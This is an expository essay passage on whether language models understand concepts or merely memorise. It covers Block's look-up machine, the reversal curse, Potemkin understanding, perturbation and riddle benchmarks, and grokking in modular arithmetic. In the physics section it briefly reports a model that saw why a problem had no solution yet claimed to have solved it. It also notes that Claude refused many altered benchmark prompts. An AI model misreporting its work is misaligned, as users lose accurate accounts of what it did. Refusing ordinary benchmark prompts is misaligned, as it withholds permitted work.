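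More practice with such procedures may not help much. Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak (2002) studied 27 Korean students who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas or mathematics, but they still had many of the familiar difficulties with basic mechanics. The number of problems students had solved hardly correlated with how well they understood the concepts. The group was small, and everyone in it had solved at least 300 problems, so the study can't rule out that the first few hundred helped.

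### A machine that stores every conversation

Block described his look-up machine in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagines a judge conversing with it by typing for an hour. The programmers have already written down every sensible conversation that could take place in that time. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and sends the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because the only intelligence in its answers is the programmers'.

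This machine passes every test that consists of asking questions. A judge can detect memorised answers when a question falls outside the stored cases, but no question does during the first hour. If the judge rewords a question, reverses it or asks the machine to apply its answer, the machine finds another entry.

Nobody could build it, because the table would be too large. Suppose a question consists of 20 tokens and each can be any of 50,000. The number of possible questions is

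50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nearly all these strings are gibberish, but discarding the gibberish does not help enough. If only 100 tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ questions, and a follow-up question of the same length would raise the number to 10⁸⁰.

Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible. Two systems could give the same answers in every conversation even if only one worked anything out, so behaviour alone does not logically settle whether a system understands. Good answers can still be strong evidence. If a stranger correctly multiplies a hundred randomly chosen pairs of six-digit numbers, it is logically possible that she had memorised the products, but nobody would take that idea seriously, because there are about 8 × 10¹¹ possible pairs.

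The same arithmetic rules out a complete table inside a chatbot. Its training text may run to tens of trillions of tokens (a few times 10¹³), a negligible fraction of 10⁴⁰. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are not literally Blockheads. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that is not in their training data.

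A subtler sceptic can still argue that people do not choose questions at random, so a system with trillions of stored words can often find something close to what a user has asked. Millière and Buckner call this interpolation, where the system handles questions that resemble its training examples and fails on those that don't. The huge number of possible questions doesn't rule this out, so researchers have to test the system on questions less like its training examples.

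### Reversed questions

Someone who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can answer both "What did Hawthorne compose?" and "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models of the time could often answer only one of these questions. The researchers invented Hawthorne, his work and other celebrities so that no model could have already learned about them, then trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the made-up facts.

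When the training sentences put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that supplied the description. When the training sentences put the name first, it never gave the right name in answer to such questions, and it did not assign the right name a higher probability than a random name from the list.

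GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. GPT-4 easily reversed facts that were stated in the prompt, so the failure concerned facts stored in its weights during training.

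*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that people rarely reverse sentences without changing their meaning. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something different from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness." A model trained on human writing may therefore be right to treat order as important. This may help to explain the reversal curse, but it doesn't justify a model's failure to name a composer.

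The gap between recalling a fact in the order of the text and recalling it in reverse has since narrowed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete a fact in its original setting, then asked about it in both directions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. With reasoning, the difference fell from 9 percentage points to 2.

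On multiple-choice tests, the models did at least about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that a model has the association in both directions but cannot always retrieve it, much as a person may recognise a name that was on the tip of her tongue. The models may also have succeeded by working backwards from the options. One of the questions asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the options include Oasis, a model can use the stored link from Oasis to the Boardwalk without needing a link in the other direction.

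Changing the training can fix a model's failure on reversed questions without giving it a single piece of knowledge that works in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small models to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence. On one set of made-up facts, accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to about 100%. It fell back to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, so the models needed practice producing that name. The activations for a fact were far from those for its reverse. In one type of model, a probe could not tell whether the step from one fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The researchers looked only for simple, linear relations and might have missed a more complicated one.

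A model that stores the two directions separately has independent entries, like the look-up machine, rather than the single belief a functionalist would expect. People do not fully meet this standard either. Most can name the letter after Q faster than the letter before it.

### Defining a concept and using it

Feynman's students could define a term but not apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for the same failure in chatbots in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named after Potemkin villages, which were false fronts. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and recognised this when asked.

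The researchers explain the failure by describing why examinations work for people. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with a few questions. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if any person who interprets the concept correctly on all of them also interprets it correctly everywhere else, and no smaller set would do. An examination built on keystones is reliable for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If models can misunderstand concepts in other ways, a model may pass without understanding the concept being tested.

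Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then gave them three tasks for each concept they had defined correctly. When the models had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme, they were wrong about 27% of the time. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate and reported an average score of 0.55. The models also failed 40% of the time both when they had to produce an example that met certain conditions and when they had to edit one.

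In another test, the models produced examples and later judged them. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own examples about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

Mancoridis and colleagues believe that no person would combine right and wrong answers in this way. Feynman's class is a counterexample to at least part of that claim, since those students could define a concept correctly without being able to use it. The researchers anticipated this objection and added correct classifications to the keystone, and the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. But they did not give the tasks to people. They judged from looking at the mistakes that someone who understood the concepts would not make them. Much stronger models have replaced all seven, so the failure rates are out of date. The method is still useful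 because asking for a definition and then for an application tests the two abilities separately in any speaker.

### Changing problems a model may have seen

A small change to a problem should cause more errors in a model that has memorised the problem than in someone who can solve it. Researchers first tried this on school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to word problems, for example that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes that a single such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

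Recent leading models withstand many such changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. The leading models were largely resilient, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar people and places with invented ones. The strongest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30% accuracy, which means it made almost 80% more errors. Familiar names evidently helped, but the model cannot have answered questions about invented people and places by retrieving stored facts about them.

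Riddles gave a much larger effect. One asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removed the trick. They made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On average, the models solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. They usually failed on the altered ones because they looked for a trick that was no longer there. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the real ones.

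The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that stored answers interfered with solving the altered riddles.

However, none of the models used extended reasoning, and the researchers asked them for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 91% of the questions correctly across both kinds. The comparison with people is also less even than it looks, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. People make similar mistakes with material they know well. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although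 they know it was Noah's ark.

A more direct way to detect memorised answers is to withhold the information needed to work them out. *Reveree* (2026) used public hacking puzzles in which the answer is a secret string hidden in a program. Claude Opus 4.7 saw only a description of each puzzle, not the program, yet it produced the exact string for 7.4% of the puzzles in one collection, which nobody could have done by reasoning. On a second collection, none of the models tested produced an exact answer.

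The length of a model's working can also help show whether it has memorised an answer. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model at a low effort setting correctly answered two problems from the 2025 AIME with about 10 tokens each. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens for the problems at the same positions in the 2026 exam, which appeared after its training. The later problems may have been harder, but 10 tokens are hardly enough to work out an answer.

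In physics, newer models do very well on the kind of exercise that Kim and Pak's students had practised. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% of problems in statics, the study of forces in structures that do not move, and Claude Opus 5 solved 91.5%. It also mentions earlier evidence that a model can identify why a mechanics problem has no solution and still report having solved it, which in a person would be a clear case of verbal behaviour.

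*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested models on research-level physics problems. On one problem, Gemini and GLM took five-dimensional formulas from a paper and failed to adapt them to the four dimensions in the question. GPT-6 Astra solved every problem but one under realistic conditions. The exception required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, so the solver had to work backwards. When models could not look anything up, Astra failed on three more, wrongly rejecting two as impossible. Models could still solve some problems that depend on specialised formulas, which suggests that they had memorised large parts of the research literature. Good physicists have also memorised much of it, and what set Astra apart from Gemini and GLM was that it took account of the conditions under which the formulas hold.

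### A network that stopped memorising

In all these tests, the tester infers from a system's answers how it reached them. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues watched a small network's method change during training. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves 17. The network saw only 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums in training.

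The model soon got every training sum right but was still bad at the others, as if it had stored a table. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have had a tiny version of Block's machine with most of the entries missing. They kept training it, and after roughly 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose steeply until it was almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

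The network had learned to add by rotation. On an ordinary clock, 9 o'clock is 270 degrees from the top and 5 hours is another 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, so the hand points to 2. The network did this on a circle with 113 positions. It represented each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle for a single step, and combined two numbers with a rule from trigonometry:

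cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

A similar rule gives sin(w(a + b)). The network then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its highest value, 1, when c is correct. If one step were 1/113 of a turn, the number next to the correct answer would score 0.998, almost as high. The network therefore added up the scores for five different step sizes, and only the correct answer scores high on all five. With a step of 52/113 of a turn, for example, the neighbouring number scores about −0.97.

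Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by altering the network. When they removed the five step sizes from its calculations, it could no longer add, and when they removed almost everything else, its accuracy slightly improved. They also found that this circuit had been growing for thousands of training passes while the network's answers to unseen sums hardly improved, so anyone judging it by its answers alone would have missed the procedure forming inside it. Accuracy rose steeply only when training, which penalised large weights, removed the stored answers.

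Goldstein and Levinstein use this example against the argument that language models have no representations because they only memorise. They argue that if a state represents the world whenever it carries information about it, memorised answers qualify and the argument fails. Memorisation is a threat only if representation requires a model of the world that supports reasoning. For that case, they point to networks that go beyond their training data. Besides modular addition, they cite the Othello network that made legal moves after an opening left out of its training data, and an experiment on colour by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. After seeing the numerical codes for some shades of red, GPT-3 could work out codes for blues. Patel and Pavlick also shifted all the codes so that remembering the usual ones would not help.

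This refutes the claim that such networks can only memorise. It doesn't show which of a chatbot's answers depend on more than memorisation, since the addition network and the Othello network each learned a single task from examples that their makers controlled. The network that predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly had also gone beyond its training data, yet its answers implied a different law of force for each sample.

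Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge research suggesting that the Othello network chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Such a network has more than a table of memorised answers but does not understand the game, much like Mazur's students with their circuits. Its rules may still give it the right expectations on nearly every board, which is all the anticipation test requires. To distinguish it from a network that does understand the game, someone would have to find a position the rules don't cover.
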